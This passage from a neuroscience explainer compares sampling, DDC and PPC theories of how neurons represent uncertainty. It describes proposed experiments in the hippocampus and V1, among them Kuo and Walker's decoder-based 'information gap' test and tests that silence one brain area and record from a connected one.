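One direct comparison of the two kinds of code comes from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. As an animal moves, activity there seems to trace a path from where the animal has just been to where it may soon be, once in each cycle of a brain rhythm called theta. The animal should be less certain about locations further ahead, so researchers can test how activity changes with uncertainty without modelling everything the animal sees. A DDC predicts that more neurons should become active as uncertainty grows, while a sampling code predicts that the represented path should vary more from cycle to cycle. Balázs Ujfalussy and Gergő Orbán tested these predictions in 2022 and favoured sampling. But the hippocampus represents more than location, so Haefner and colleagues think the conclusion might not hold under a broader account of what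 it represents.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, by Po-Chen Kuo and Edgar Walker, proposes a way to tell whether V1 carries a likelihood or a posterior. An animal sees patterns in two contexts, each with its own cue and distribution of tilts. The response to the same pattern should change with the context if V1 carries the posterior, but stay the same if V1 carries the likelihood.

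To measure this, the experimenter trains two decoders on the neurons' activity. One recovers the likelihood, which the experimenter then combines with the known prior, and the other recovers the posterior directly. Suppose leftward tilts have a probability of 0.8 in context A and 0.2 in context B, and the contexts are equally common. The animal makes a measurement that is twice as probable for a leftward tilt as for a rightward one. The correct posterior probability of a leftward tilt is then 89 per cent in A and 33 per cent in B. If V1 carries only the likelihood, its activity is the same in both contexts, and the best output a posterior decoder can give is 67 per cent each time.

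The likelihood decoder can also fail. Suppose a measurement in context A favours rightward tilts by 4 to 1, and one in context B favours leftward tilts by 4 to 1. Each measurement cancels its context's prior, leaving a posterior of 50 per cent for each direction. If V1 carries the posterior, its activity is the same in both cases, so a decoder cannot recover the likelihood from it.

Kuo and Walker call the expected difference in performance between the two decoders the *information gap*. They calculated which pairs of distributions would make this gap large. If the distributions are too similar, the prior hardly matters, but if they are too far apart, the animal will rarely see the same tilt in both contexts. For low-contrast patterns, they recommend bell-shaped distributions centred 30° apart, each with a standard deviation of about 20°. A posterior code in V1 would be harder to confirm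 than a likelihood code, because the gap it produces can be ten times smaller.

Most existing recordings can't answer the question because they come from experiments with only one context. If the prior never changes, a decoder can learn to convert the likelihood into the posterior, or vice versa. Kuo and Walker confirmed this with 169 sessions of public Allen Institute recordings, in which the decoders did not differ significantly (difference 0.0024 ± 0.064, p = 0.63). Both hypotheses predict no difference, so this result doesn't favor either.

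Even a clear result from two contexts would not show whether neurons carry samples or parameters. Kuo and Walker use PPCs as their example of a likelihood code and sampling as their example of a posterior code, but a PPC that included the prior would also change with the context.

Haefner and colleagues describe another test, which uses an ambiguous image whose posterior is an equal mixture of the posteriors for two clear images. With a sampling code or a DDC, the average response to the ambiguous image should be halfway between the average responses to the clear ones. With a PPC it generally should not be, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Researchers would not need to know exactly what each neuron represents, but they would need a good reason to think that the posteriors mix in this way.

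They also suggest silencing one brain area, by cooling it or with light, and recording from a connected one. In a sampling code, a silent neuron represents a value of zero, as if the brain were certain that a feature was absent. This should make the brain more certain about related features, so activity in the connected area should become less variable. In a PPC, a silent neuron adds nothing to the log probability of any value, so silence represents a lack of information. The connected area should become less certain, and its average activity should fall.

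The test would be harder to interpret than this contrast suggests. Silencing an area also removes input that normally excites its neighbours, so their activity might fall whichever code the brain uses. Variability usually falls when average activity does, so a sampling theorist could claim the same result as support. An experimenter would need to compare variability at matched firing rates, as Farzmahdi and colleagues did when they changed the size of the images.
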